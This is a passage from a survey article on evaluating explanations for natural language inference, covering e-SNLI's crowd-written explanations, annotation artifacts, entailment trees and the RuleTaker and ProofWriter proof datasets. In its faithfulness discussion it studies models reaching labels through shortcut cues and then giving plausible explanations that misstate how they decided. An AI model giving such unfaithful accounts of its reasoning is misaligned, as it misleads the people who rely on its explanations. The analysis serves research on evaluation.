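# Evaluating explanations for natural language inference: free text, proofs and entailment trees

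## What an explanation of an inference is, and what can be checked about it

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. The task dates from the mid-2000s, when researchers called it "recognising textual entailment", and they have used it ever since to test whether machines understand what sentences mean. An explanation is whatever a person or a model offers as the reason for the label.

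The premise "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background" and the hypothesis "A woman is playing an instrument" have the label entailment, and the obvious explanation is "A violin is an instrument". If the hypothesis were "A woman is playing the violin for her friends", the label would be neutral, because the premise contains no information about an audience. If it were "The woman is sleeping", the label would be contradiction.

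Entailment here is looser than in logic because it can depend on knowledge of the world. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), some 570,000 pairs, by giving crowd workers photo captions. For each caption, workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, "using only the caption and what you know about the world". The violin premise, for example, doesn't state that violins are instruments, so the reader has to supply that fact, and the explanation states it. The labels also assume that both captions describe the same scene. Otherwise "The woman is sleeping" would contradict nothing, because some other woman could be asleep. People also disagree about borderline cases. Of the roughly 57,000 pairs that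 Bowman and colleagues had five people label, all five agreed on 58%, and at least three agreed on 98%.

### Why a correct label is weak evidence

A system can often get the label right without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of adjacent words. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test labels right, while always giving the most common label gets 34.3%. The classifier is long out of date, but the cause lies in the data. Workers fall into habits when they must invent captions quickly. They replace "dog" with "animal" to get an entailment, add a purpose to get a neutral caption, and negate something or say that people are sleeping to get a contradiction. "Instrument" is one of the five words most strongly tied to entailment in SNLI, so a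 classifier could label the violin pair correctly without any information about the violin. The two variants above have the same problem. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added human-written explanations to SNLI, gives "friends" as a typical word of neutral hypotheses and "sleeping" as a typical word of contradictions.

The violin pair is still a reasonable item, because its label is right and NLI ought to test knowledge such as that a violin is an instrument. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is in the distribution of the examples, not in any single one. The problem remains when language models write the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the SNLI instructions, and classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy.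 The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions.

For current models the picture is odder. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, along with older systems, on MNLI (a successor to SNLI with more varied texts) after deleting every noun. That treatment would reduce the violin pair to something like "A smiling is playing the in of a turquoise" and "A is playing an", which no human reader could label. They then measured how much of each system's above-chance performance survived:

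$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{pert}}$ and $s_{\text{clean}}$ are the scores on the damaged and the intact text, and $c$ is chance, one third for three labels. Every system that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance score. RoBERTa, an older model trained for the task, kept the most. It was correct 87.8% of the time with the nouns, which implies roughly 73% without them. On ANLI, a benchmark whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, the same systems kept 14–29%.

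The models can draw inferences without the best-known cues. All eight got 93–98% right on 148 new items written without them, though the items are fairly easy and usually only one volunteer checked each. But a score on a familiar benchmark doesn't show whether the models drew the inference or relied on cues. A similar problem arises on much harder material. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined frontier models on science benchmarks and judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct came from guessing, numerical search or other invalid shortcuts.

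Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, gives two reasons for making a model produce an explanation. The requirement narrows the ways in which the model can reach its label, and the explanation gives people something to inspect. Both reasons depend on someone being able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### The violin example in three forms

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations in *Teach Me to Explain* and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations.

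A highlight marks words of the input:

- A smiling woman is playing the **violin** in front of a turquoise background.
- A woman is playing an **instrument**.

Researchers want highlights to be compact and sufficient, meaning that the marked words alone support the label. Some also want them to be comprehensive, meaning that the unmarked words contain no evidence for the label. The highlight above marks too few words to be sufficient, and should probably include "woman" and "playing" as well. A larger problem is that a highlight doesn't show how the words are related. An annotator could mark the same two words if the hypothesis were "Nobody is playing an instrument", where the label is contradiction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes highlights that score pairs of words and so link "violin" to "instrument", but they don't name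 the relation, so the reader still has to supply "is a kind of". Abzianidze does not count highlighted words as explanations, for much the same reason.

A free-text explanation states the relation, as in "A violin is an instrument", and can use words absent from the input. But that sentence alone doesn't determine the label, because it would serve equally well for "Nobody is playing an instrument". Camburu and colleagues note that "A woman is a person" can likewise justify an entailment or a contradiction, depending on the pair.

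A structured explanation has a fixed form. (Marked words have one too, so in a wide sense highlights are structured; Wiegreffe and Marasović keep them apart because they consist only of pieces of the input.) One common form is a tree of sentences, or entailment tree, written here as numbered lines:

1. Premise: A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background.
2. From 1: A woman is playing a violin.
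3. Known fact: A violin is an instrument.
4. From 2 and 3: A woman is playing an instrument.

Another form is a proof in logical notation. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) uses this very pair as an illustration. Leaving out the smile and the background, the premise becomes

$$\text{Woman}(x) \land \text{Violin}(y) \land \text{Playing}(e) \land \text{Agent}(e,x) \land \text{Patient}(e,y)$$

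where $e$ is the event of playing, $x$ is whoever does the playing and $y$ is the thing she plays. The explanation turns into a rule, $\forall y\,(\text{Violin}(y) \to \text{Instrument}(y))$, and applying the rule gives the hypothesis, which is the same formula with $\text{Instrument}(y)$ in place of $\text{Violin}(y)$.

Explanations vary in how much structure they have. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) defines a free-form explanation as a sequence of propositions and a deductive one as a sequence of propositions plus a relation that connects them. The numbered lines above are deductive because the relation holds between lines 1 and 2, and between line 4 and each of lines 2 and 3. The paper's richest class, the argumentative explanation, consists of whole arguments that can support or attack one another, so it could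 include the objection that the violin is a toy.

Granularity is how small the steps of an explanation are, and so how much each step leaves unexplained. The one-sentence explanation goes from premise to hypothesis in one step. The tree has a separate step for dropping the smile and the background. Neither explains why one may replace "violin" with "instrument" in this sentence, and that replacement isn't always valid. For example, "No woman is playing a violin" does not entail "No woman is playing an instrument". Abzianidze objects to entailment trees because each step is itself a small NLI problem with the label entailment and no explanation.

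Naturalness is how closely an explanation's sentences and inferences resemble those that people write and make. The logical formula scores low, but plain English can too. For example, a dataset of machine-written proofs includes the rule "If someone is blue then they are kind", which is grammatical but isn't how people reason about each other.

Coverage is the range of labels and kinds of inference for which a dataset has explanations. Neutral pairs are harder to explain than entailments and contradictions because there is nothing to prove, and the explanation has to state what is missing, as in "The premise does not mention an audience". This is easy to do in free text, but proofs and trees mostly don't do it, and some collections of them leave out the neutral label.

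### Four questions about one explanation

People often ask whether an explanation is good without saying in what respect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, with faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what led the model to its answer. For NLI, it also helps to ask separately whether the explanation resembles a reference explanation and whether the hypothesis follows from the explanation being evaluated. For the violin pair, the reference might be "A violin is an instrument".

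Resemblance is the easiest to check, because a program can do it. The explanation "An instrument is a violin" has the same five words as the reference, so it gets full marks when individual words are compared, and even half of its adjacent word pairs match. But it reverses the implication, so the fact that a woman is playing a violin no longer implies that she is playing an instrument. This kind of mistake is real, and *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas, 2021) includes it in the class of logical errors used to grade human-written explanations. Conversely, "Violins are musical instruments" is just as good as the reference but shares no exact word with it.

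An explanation can also convince people without supporting the hypothesis. A reader in a hurry would probably accept "Musicians often smile while playing their instruments, and this woman is smiling as she plays", which is on topic and contains nothing false. But people also smile while playing chess, and the step from violin to instrument is missing. Valentino and colleagues analysed human-written explanations from three datasets and found that most were coherent on the surface but logically invalid, sometimes because of an outright error and sometimes because a premise was missing. Readers fill such gaps without noticing, so asking them whether they are convinced is a poor test of logic. For highlights, researchers usually measure plausibility by overlap with the words that annotators marked, which measures resemblance to the annotators' choices rather than how convincing the highlights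 are.

Logical validity means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise and the explanation are true. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, write the condition as

$$p \cup E \models h$$

with $p$ the premise, $E$ the set of facts in the explanation and $h$ the hypothesis. "Anything a smiling woman plays is an instrument" meets it. The sentence is also absurd, as any smiling footballer could confirm, and it would convince nobody. Validity is a matter of what follows from what, and it leaves open whether the explanation is true. It doesn't guarantee that anything gets explained, either: the hypothesis offered as its own explanation passes. So does "No woman is smiling", because it contradicts the premise and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Quan and colleagues guard against that last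 case by having their prover try to derive "False". If it succeeds, something in the formulas is inconsistent.

Unlike the other properties, faithfulness concerns the model and not the pair of sentences. A model might label the violin pair as entailment because the hypothesis contains the word "instrument", and then print "A violin is an instrument". This explanation matches the reference exactly, people find it convincing and the hypothesis follows from it, but it is a false account of what the model did. The faithful explanation would be "The hypothesis contains 'instrument', and hypotheses with that word are usually labelled entailment", which does not resemble the reference and gives no reason why the hypothesis should be true of this woman.

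Reading the explanation can't settle this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that the explanation helps users make better decisions doesn't settle it either; Sun calls that quality utility and treats it separately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers. It is also doubtful that asking the model would help. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates explanations of itself by the same process as its answers, with no access to information about how it reached the prediction.

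The remaining check is to change the input and see how the model's prediction changes. If the imaginary model above still predicts entailment after the premise is deleted, the violin played no part in its prediction. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) apply a version of this test to highlights. They keep the 20% of words that a highlighting method ranks highest, delete or replace the rest, and measure how much of the model's original prediction remains. They then do the same with 50 random sets of words of equal size. The highlight's win rate is the share of random sets it beats. On e-SNLI, they compared win rates with the overlap between the model's highlights and human ones, and found no detectable correlation ($|r| < 0.04$) for any model. This gives no evidence that highlights closer to human ones are more faithful, although the models were small and the test, with about 400 examples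 per model, could have missed a weak correlation.

The result of this measure can depend on how the input is altered. Basu and Chakraborty tested highlights taken from the attention weights of one Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI. The highlights beat 86.4% of the random sets when they deleted the remaining words, but only 42.6% when they replaced those words with words from other examples. The same highlights are therefore faithful when tested by deletion but worse than chance when tested by replacement. Anyone who reports that an explanation is faithful should also report how they altered the input, and preferably alter it in more than one way.

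## Collecting free-text explanations: e-SNLI

e-SNLI is the largest of the free-text datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed. Camburu and colleagues paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to explain the label of every pair in SNLI. Sun reports 549,367 training pairs, 9,842 validation pairs and 9,824 test pairs. Training pairs have one explanation each, while validation and test pairs have three, for a total of roughly 608,000 explanations.

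### From highlighted words to a sentence

Workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the label, so they justified an answer that other people had already chosen. They first highlighted the words they considered essential, following rules that depended on the label.

| Label | Words in the premise | Words in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one | optional, but encouraged |
| Contradiction | at least one | at least one |
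| Neutral | not allowed | at least one |

According to Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, the rule for neutral pairs was needed because workers tended to get these pairs backwards and pick out details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis. With the hypothesis "A woman is playing the violin for her friends", for example, a worker might have highlighted the turquoise background in the premise instead of the friends in the hypothesis. The other two labels caused less trouble because contradictions usually work in both directions, and for entailments people naturally write "A dog is an animal" rather than "An animal is a dog".

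The worker then wrote an explanation using the highlighted words, at least half of which had to appear with the same spelling. Camburu and colleagues didn't require all of them because that might have produced ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also had to include words the worker had not highlighted, since a correct explanation has to state some link between the keywords. The browser rejected any explanation shorter than three tokens (words or punctuation marks) and any copy of the premise or the hypothesis.

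These checks only test an explanation's form. A worker who highlighted "violin" and "instrument" could have written "She loves her violin and her instrument" and passed every check without explaining anything.

The instructions also asked for self-contained explanations, which make sense to someone who hasn't read the pair. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", though the second is a good answer for a reader who can see the pair. Self-containment was a design choice for the dataset, and Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against treating it as a requirement for every valid explanation.

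### Stock phrases

Some workers pasted both sentences into a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which only restates the label. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, 56 by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count, and looked for explanations within ten single-character edits of one. They found such explanations in 11% of the dataset, and workers rewrote them.

The check for copied sentences missed some, probably because a few extra words are enough to exceed ten characters. *NILE* (2020), which later trained models on e-SNLI, dropped every training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis. About 532,000 examples remained, so about 17,000 explanations (3%) had a full sentence copied into them.

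Even the good explanations follow patterns. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) says that most e-SNLI explanations fit a set of templates specific to each label, and attributes this to the task, since the collection rules didn't require it. Wiegreffe and Marasović give "X is another form of Y" as an example for entailment. They argue that an explanation can fit a template and still be informative. This seems right, since a worker had to know what a violin is to write "A violin is a form of instrument". Because of these patterns, a classifier can usually guess the label from the explanation alone.

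### Grading by the number of arguments

Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct). They counted uninformative, template-like explanations as incorrect. If a pair needed $n$ arguments and the explanation gave $k$ of them, the score was $k/n$. According to the thesis, this partial credit applied only to entailment, and one correct argument earned full marks for neutral and contradictory pairs.

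The difference has a logical basis. Most hypotheses make several claims at once:

$$h = h_1 \land h_2 \land \dots \land h_n$$

The premise entails $h$ only if it entails all of the claims, so an explanation has to cover each claim that isn't obvious. The premise contradicts $h$ if it rules out even one claim. For a neutral pair, one claim that the premise leaves open shows that the label isn't entailment. The label could still be contradiction, because the premise might rule out another claim, but the grading didn't account for this.

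One test pair shows how partial credit worked. In the premise, three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is "Three hood wearing people pose for a picture". Camburu and colleagues counted three necessary arguments, presumably that men are people, that men in hoods are wearing hoods, and that standing in front of a camera amounts to posing. One of their models said only that the men are people and scored 0.33. They remarked that this was arguably the easiest of the three arguments.

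For the human explanations, the results were as follows.

| Label | Needed for full marks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | every required argument | 19.55% |
| Neutral | one correct argument | 7.26% |
| Contradiction | one correct argument | 9.38% |
| All labels | | 9.62% |

The last figure, 9.62%, doesn't fit the other three. SNLI has about the same number of pairs for each label, and the plain average of the three rates is 12.06%. Entailments would have to make up less than a fifth of the sample to bring the overall rate down to 9.62%. Either the sample was unbalanced or one of the numbers is wrong, so 12% is probably the better error rate to use for the whole dataset.

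Part of the gap between entailment and the other labels comes from the grading. A worker who always gave one correct argument would get full marks on every neutral pair, but only half marks on an entailment pair that needed two. Camburu and colleagues also found that workers, who had an incentive to keep explanations short, often stopped after one argument.

The other cause is that many entailments leave almost nothing to explain. SNLI's caption writers often seem to have produced the hypothesis by just deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain no word that isn't also in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Workers tended to repeat the hypothesis as their explanation for such pairs. The thesis concedes that this repetition isn't strictly a mistake when there is nothing salient to explain,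 but counts it as one because the worker could still have written an argument.

Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, quotes two examples. In the first, the premise is about men in green hats who "appear to be attending a gay pride festival", the hypothesis is "Men are attending a festival", and the explanation is "The men are attending the festival". This only restates the hypothesis, although the inference needed explaining, because people who appear to be attending a festival might not be. In the second, the premise has bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker explained that the spectators imply a bike competition, but spectators don't imply one, and the hypothesis doesn't mention a competition.

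Camburu and colleagues used the same grading to test whether explanations are harder than labels to get right without the premise. They trained a small neural network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone, and its first 100 test explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. A network with the same design, also given only the hypothesis, got 66 of the 100 labels right. They concluded that word patterns in the hypotheses are about ten times less useful for producing explanations than for producing labels. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since guessing gets a third of the labels right and these 2018 networks wrote poorly. Even with the premise, a similar network gave proper explanations for only about a third of the labels it got right. Still, a system that predicts entailment from the word "instrument" would need more than that word to write "A violin is an instrument".

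### One link at a time

e-SNLI has explanations for all three labels, including neutral, but its subject matter is narrow. The photo captions all come from one collection, Flickr30K, and the explanations are about what people are wearing, holding and doing. When the premise is that an adult holds a stick and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed, the explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed".

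Camburu and colleagues tested one of their trained networks on other datasets without further training. Among the pairs it labelled correctly, 30.64% of its explanations were correct on SICK, which is simple and resembles SNLI, and 1.92% were correct on the more varied MNLI, where most were nonsense or off topic. A current model would bring knowledge from outside e-SNLI, so these figures don't show how well it would do. But e-SNLI still contains no human explanations of arguments or news reports.

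The explanations are short, usually a single sentence. Abzianidze found that in the development (validation) set, the longest explanations average about 18.3 tokens and the shortest about 9.1. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that human explanations average about 11 words, while model-written explanations of e-SNLI pairs average between 23 and 77, depending on the model and the type of explanation. When the researchers put explanations into prompts as examples for a model to learn from, the short human ones often worked as well as the longer ones or better.

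An 11-word sentence can state about one step of reasoning. For the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", the worker wrote "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it". The worker linked leaning to touching but didn't explain why leaning over a truck should involve touching it, which isn't always so. The reader also has to know that a pickup is a truck. Gaps like these are one reason so many human-written explanations fail a strict test of logic.

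More careful workers would have closed only some of the gaps. Tan draws on the psychology of explanation to argue that people give the nearest cause of a conclusion, which he calls a proximal mechanism, and take the rest for granted. In his fact-checking example, a text introduces the album *No Way Out* and continues "It was released on July 1, 1997", and the claim to check is that the album came out in 1997. A thorough explanation would be that "it" refers to the album and that the date belongs to "released". Even this leaves out the fact that 1997 is a year and the rules of logic that lead to the conclusion, which people don't write down and readers wouldn't want spelled out.

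Tan also doubts that people always know the reasons they are asked for. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why it does. Explaining a judgement also means reporting on one's own thinking, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that such reports can be badly wrong. An admissions officer, for example, may cite legitimate qualifications to justify a preference that really rests on race. The e-SNLI workers had the added difficulty of explaining a label that somebody else had picked. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that a worker who isn't sure the label is right can offer only a hypothesis or a guess. They recommend collecting the label and the explanation from the same person or, failing that, checking whether the worker agrees with the label.

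### Different reasons for the same label

If each person gives only one link, different people may give different ones. To measure this, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LITEX*, took 1,002 e-SNLI pairs and sorted the three explanations for each pair into eight categories. The first six categories in the table depend on the text, and the last two on knowledge of the world.

| Category | What the explanation relies on | Example from e-SNLI |
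|---|---|---|
| Coreference | two expressions refer to the same person or thing | "The person biking in the hypothesis is the naked man" |
| Syntactic | the same meaning in a different sentence structure | "The women were walking downtown" rephrases the premise (shortened) |
| Semantic | related meanings of words | "A red plaid hat is a specific type of hat" |
| Pragmatic | what people would take a statement to imply | "Woman riding a bike means she is on a bike" |
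| Absence of mention | information that the premise lacks | "It does not say anything about there being a lake" |
| Logic conflict | things that can't both be true | "Three is not two" |
| Factual knowledge | everyday facts | "Not all houses have swimming pools" |
| Inferential knowledge | customs, norms and typical causes | A girl in a blue dress needn't be a flower girl (shortened) |

One trained annotator did the sorting. To check that the categories were usable, a second annotator joined the first on 201 explanations of other pairs, and Hong and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa:

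$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two annotators agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, so a score of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.862, which is high. The disagreements were mostly about neighbouring categories. In one example, a man poses in the premise and walks in the hypothesis. One annotator put the explanation "Poses is different from walks" under factual knowledge, and the other put it under logic conflict.

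For 613 of the 1,002 pairs (61.2%), the explanations fell into more than one category. This happened for 78% of entailments, 57% of contradictions and 48% of neutral pairs. One would expect entailments to vary the most if they need several arguments and each worker supplies a different one.

Some of the variation between explanations reflects real differences in reasoning. Hong and colleagues describe a pair where two workers highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska. Both explanations support the label but have almost nothing else in common, so a system that produced one would look wrong when compared with the other.

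The categories can also make similar explanations look different, or group a good explanation with a bad one. In another pair, a person works at a steel apparatus outdoors "with a pile of coconuts on the ground", and the hypothesis is "A person is near a pile of coconuts". One worker wrote "With a pile of coconuts implies near a pile of coconuts", which the annotator classed as semantic. Another worker made practically the same point, that a person who is with the coconuts is near them, but the annotator classed it as inferential knowledge. The third explanation, "A person standing near a pile of coconuts would be standing outside", went in that category too, although it reasons backwards, from the hypothesis to something already in the premise. The taxonomy classifies explanations by the kind of reason given, not by whether the reason is good, so 61.2% is not the share of pairs with several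 valid explanations.

### When people disagree about the label

Because e-SNLI workers were given the label with each pair, the dataset can't show how reasons and labels vary together. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), Hong, Chen and colleagues therefore applied the same categories to two smaller datasets whose annotators chose the labels they explained. LiveNLI has 1,404 explanations of 122 pairs from MNLI, and VariErr has 1,933 explanations of 500 pairs. Agreement on the categories remained high, with a kappa of 0.828 for LiveNLI and 0.792 for VariErr.

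They compared four annotators in each dataset. When all four VariErr annotators had chosen the same label, any two of their explanations fell into the same category 76% of the time, against 50% when the four had used all three labels. For LiveNLI the figures were 62% and 54%, so annotators there who agreed on the label were only slightly more likely to agree on the reason. The link was stronger in the other direction, as annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label. This is partly due to the categories themselves, since pointing out that the premise doesn't mention something nearly always goes with the neutral label.

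There are exceptions. One premise in both datasets is about an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what would count as evidence for or against them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Four of the eight annotators chose neutral and four chose contradiction. One who chose neutral explained that there is no information about whether the hunches were plausible. One who chose contradiction made much the same point, writing "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic". These two annotators read the text the same way but differed over how to label an unsupported claim. Others disagreed with them about what the text implies. One argued that an author who plans to write about a topic probably knows something about it, so the hunches would be at least somewhat realistic.

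Annotators also differ in the kinds of reason they give. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%, although they explained largely the same pairs. Such differences matter for e-SNLI if a few people wrote a large part of it. Camburu and colleagues report 6,325 workers, and the thesis gives an average of 86 explanations each, which is close to what the size of the dataset implies. Camburu and colleagues give the average as 860, and Wiegreffe and Marasović cite that number as a sign that the pool of annotators was too small. However, an average of 860 would mean over five million explanations, about nine times as many as the dataset contains.

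Even with the misprint corrected, the habits of a few prolific workers could still affect much of the dataset. Both documents give a standard deviation of 403, and with an average of 86 that is only possible if most workers wrote very few explanations and some wrote thousands. e-SNLI doesn't include annotator identifiers, so its users can't tell which explanations came from the same person.

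## Generating proofs from stated facts and rules: RuleTaker and ProofWriter

Nobody can list every good explanation of an e-SNLI pair, so there is no complete answer key. A program that generates its own problems can produce one. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) used such a program in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* to build RuleTaker, a dataset of short texts made up of facts and rules, each with statements to judge true or false. The models they trained on it, also called RuleTaker, output only an answer. The program had also recorded the proofs, and two later systems, PRover and ProofWriter, were trained to output both the answer and its proof.

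### From random facts to a proof tree

The program first generates up to 16 facts and 9 rules in logical notation, drawing names, attributes and verbs at random from short lists. A fact either gives someone an attribute ("Erin is blue") or relates two animals ("The cat chases the dog"). A rule has one or two conditions and a conclusion. Because the draw is random, a rule such as "If someone is blue then they are kind" has no basis in the world, so general knowledge doesn't help answer the questions.

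A solver then applies the rules to the facts, adds each conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. The program discards any set of facts and rules that is inconsistent or needs too few inference steps. It picks statements to ask about from the remaining sets and uses templates to turn everything into English. The rule above could also be phrased as "All blue people are kind".

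A question's depth is the number of rules one has to apply in a row to reach the statement. At depth 0, the statement is already in the text. Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, use a text that includes these three sentences:

- Fact 1: Charlie is blue.
- Rule 1: If someone is blue then they are kind.
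- Rule 2: Kind people are young.

To prove "Charlie is young", the solver first combines fact 1 with rule 1 and gets "Charlie is kind". It then combines that conclusion with rule 2. Written as a tree with the statement at the top, the proof is:

```
Charlie is young
└─ Rule 2
   └─ Charlie is kind
      └─ Rule 1
         └─ Fact 1: Charlie is blue
```

The tree has no branches because each rule has a single condition. The original text goes on to say that Charlie is big and that anyone big and young is quiet, so a proof of "Charlie is quiet" would branch at that rule. ProofWriter is a language model and has to output a line of text, so it writes the tree above as

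`# rule2%conc1 # rule1%conc2 fact1`

Here "#" introduces a rule, "%" attaches the rule's conclusion, and whatever satisfies the rule comes next. A list at the end defines conc1 as "Charlie is young" and conc2 as "Charlie is kind".

### Closed and open worlds

Suppose the three sentences are the whole text and the statement is "Charlie is quiet". Nothing in the text proves the statement, so RuleTaker labels it false. This follows from the closed-world assumption that the text is complete. The solver can therefore conclude "not X" whenever it fails to prove X, which is called negation as failure. Tafjord and colleagues added a version with the open-world assumption, under which the text may be incomplete and an unproven statement is "unknown".

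| Statement | Closed world | Open world | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie is young | true | true | two steps |
| Charlie is not young | false | false | two steps, to the opposite |
| Charlie is quiet | false | unknown | none |
| Charlie is not quiet | true | unknown | none |

In NLI terms, true corresponds to entailment, false to contradiction and unknown to neutral. The closed-world assumption leaves no neutral label, so neutral pairs must be labeled as entailment or contradiction. "A woman is playing the violin for her friends" would be false, because the premise doesn't mention friends. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, noting that if their model is given only the rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", it concludes that the car isn't working because it can't prove that the car has gas.

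Sometimes the closed world is closer to how people reason. In one of the hand-written test texts, Arthur is a bird, and one rule is "If someone is a bird and not abnormal then they can fly". Nothing proves that Arthur is abnormal, so in a closed world Arthur can fly. In an open world the answer would be "unknown", although most people would assume a bird can fly unless told otherwise.

Anyone who uses these data has to tell the model which assumption applies. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) uses both versions of ProofWriter, but its closed-world prompt doesn't say that unprovable statements count as false. The prompt specifies "classical deductive reasoning" and offers only true and false as labels, so a model that followed it literally would have no correct label for "Charlie is quiet".

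For an unknown statement, ProofWriter's correct output is the word "None". Abzianidze counts this as a shortcoming because it leaves the neutral label without an explanation. The nearest substitute is another task in the ProofWriter paper, in which the model must list every fact that would, on its own, make an unproven statement provable. In one example the statement is "Dave is rough", and the answer is "Dave is young" or "Dave is smart". This answer can be turned into a decent explanation of a neutral label, namely that neither fact is in the text. ProofWriter got the whole list right for about 94% of questions. However, the published list in this example is incomplete, because under another rule in the same text a third attribute would also make Dave smart, and therefore rough.

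### What the RuleTaker models could do

Clark and colleagues built the RuleTaker models by training RoBERTa to answer true or false. The models got 99% of test questions right. A model trained only on questions with proofs up to depth 3 also got 98.8% right at depth 4 and 97.6% at depth 5. But a model trained only up to depth 2 got 71% right at depth 3 and 37% at depth 5, which is worse than guessing.

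The model gave these answers without reasons, but Clark and colleagues tried to recover some by deleting one sentence of the text at a time. If the answer flipped from true to false, they inferred that the model had relied on the deleted sentence. For over 70% of the provable statements, this method found exactly the sentences necessary for the proof. But when they deleted a necessary sentence, the answer flipped only 81% of the time. Otherwise, the model still answered "true" even though the text no longer supported it.

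### Proofs beside the answer and proofs that lead to it

PRover (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) adds two classifiers to the RuleTaker design. The first predicts whether each fact or rule belongs in the proof, and the second predicts whether an arrow connects each pair of sentences. An optimiser then picks the most probable set of arrows that forms a legal graph, which must be connected and have no arrows between two facts. A special node stands for anything that the proof assumes by negation as failure.

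PRover predicts the answer with a separate classifier that doesn't receive the proof. The system could therefore answer correctly but give a wrong proof, and it often did so at greater depths.

ProofWriter's simpler version generates the answer and the whole proof as one string. These are the percentages that the two systems got right on RuleTaker's depth-5 dataset in 2020:

| Depth | PRover, answer | PRover, proof | ProofWriter, answer | ProofWriter, proof |
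|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 80.5 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 99.3 | 86.4 |
| All | 99.3 | 87.1 | 99.2 | 96.2 |

At depth 5, PRover got nearly all its answers right but about a third of its proofs wrong. ProofWriter did better, but it was built on a much larger model (11 billion parameters), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generating proofs as text.

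The other version of ProofWriter works step by step. The model receives the text and produces one conclusion that follows from a single rule, such as "Charlie is kind". The program around it adds the conclusion to the text and runs the model again, until the model outputs "None". The program then looks for the statement, or its opposite, among the conclusions and assembles a proof from the steps that led to it.

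Generating proofs step by step helps most when the proofs are long. Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on texts up to depth 3 and tested them at depth 5 in a closed world. The all-at-once version got 27.4% of the proofs right, and the step-by-step version got 87.8%. However, the step-by-step version does unnecessary work, because it derives every conclusion it can, up to 21 for some texts, before using the question.

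Tafjord and colleagues also call the step-by-step proofs faithful, because the model took those steps. This faithfulness covers only the sequence of steps, from which the program computes the answer. Within a step, the network might have produced "Charlie is kind" for any reason.

### Scoring a proof by exact match

A generated proof $\hat{P}$ is a set of nodes and arrows. If $P_1, \dots, P_n$ are all the correct proofs of the statement, its score is

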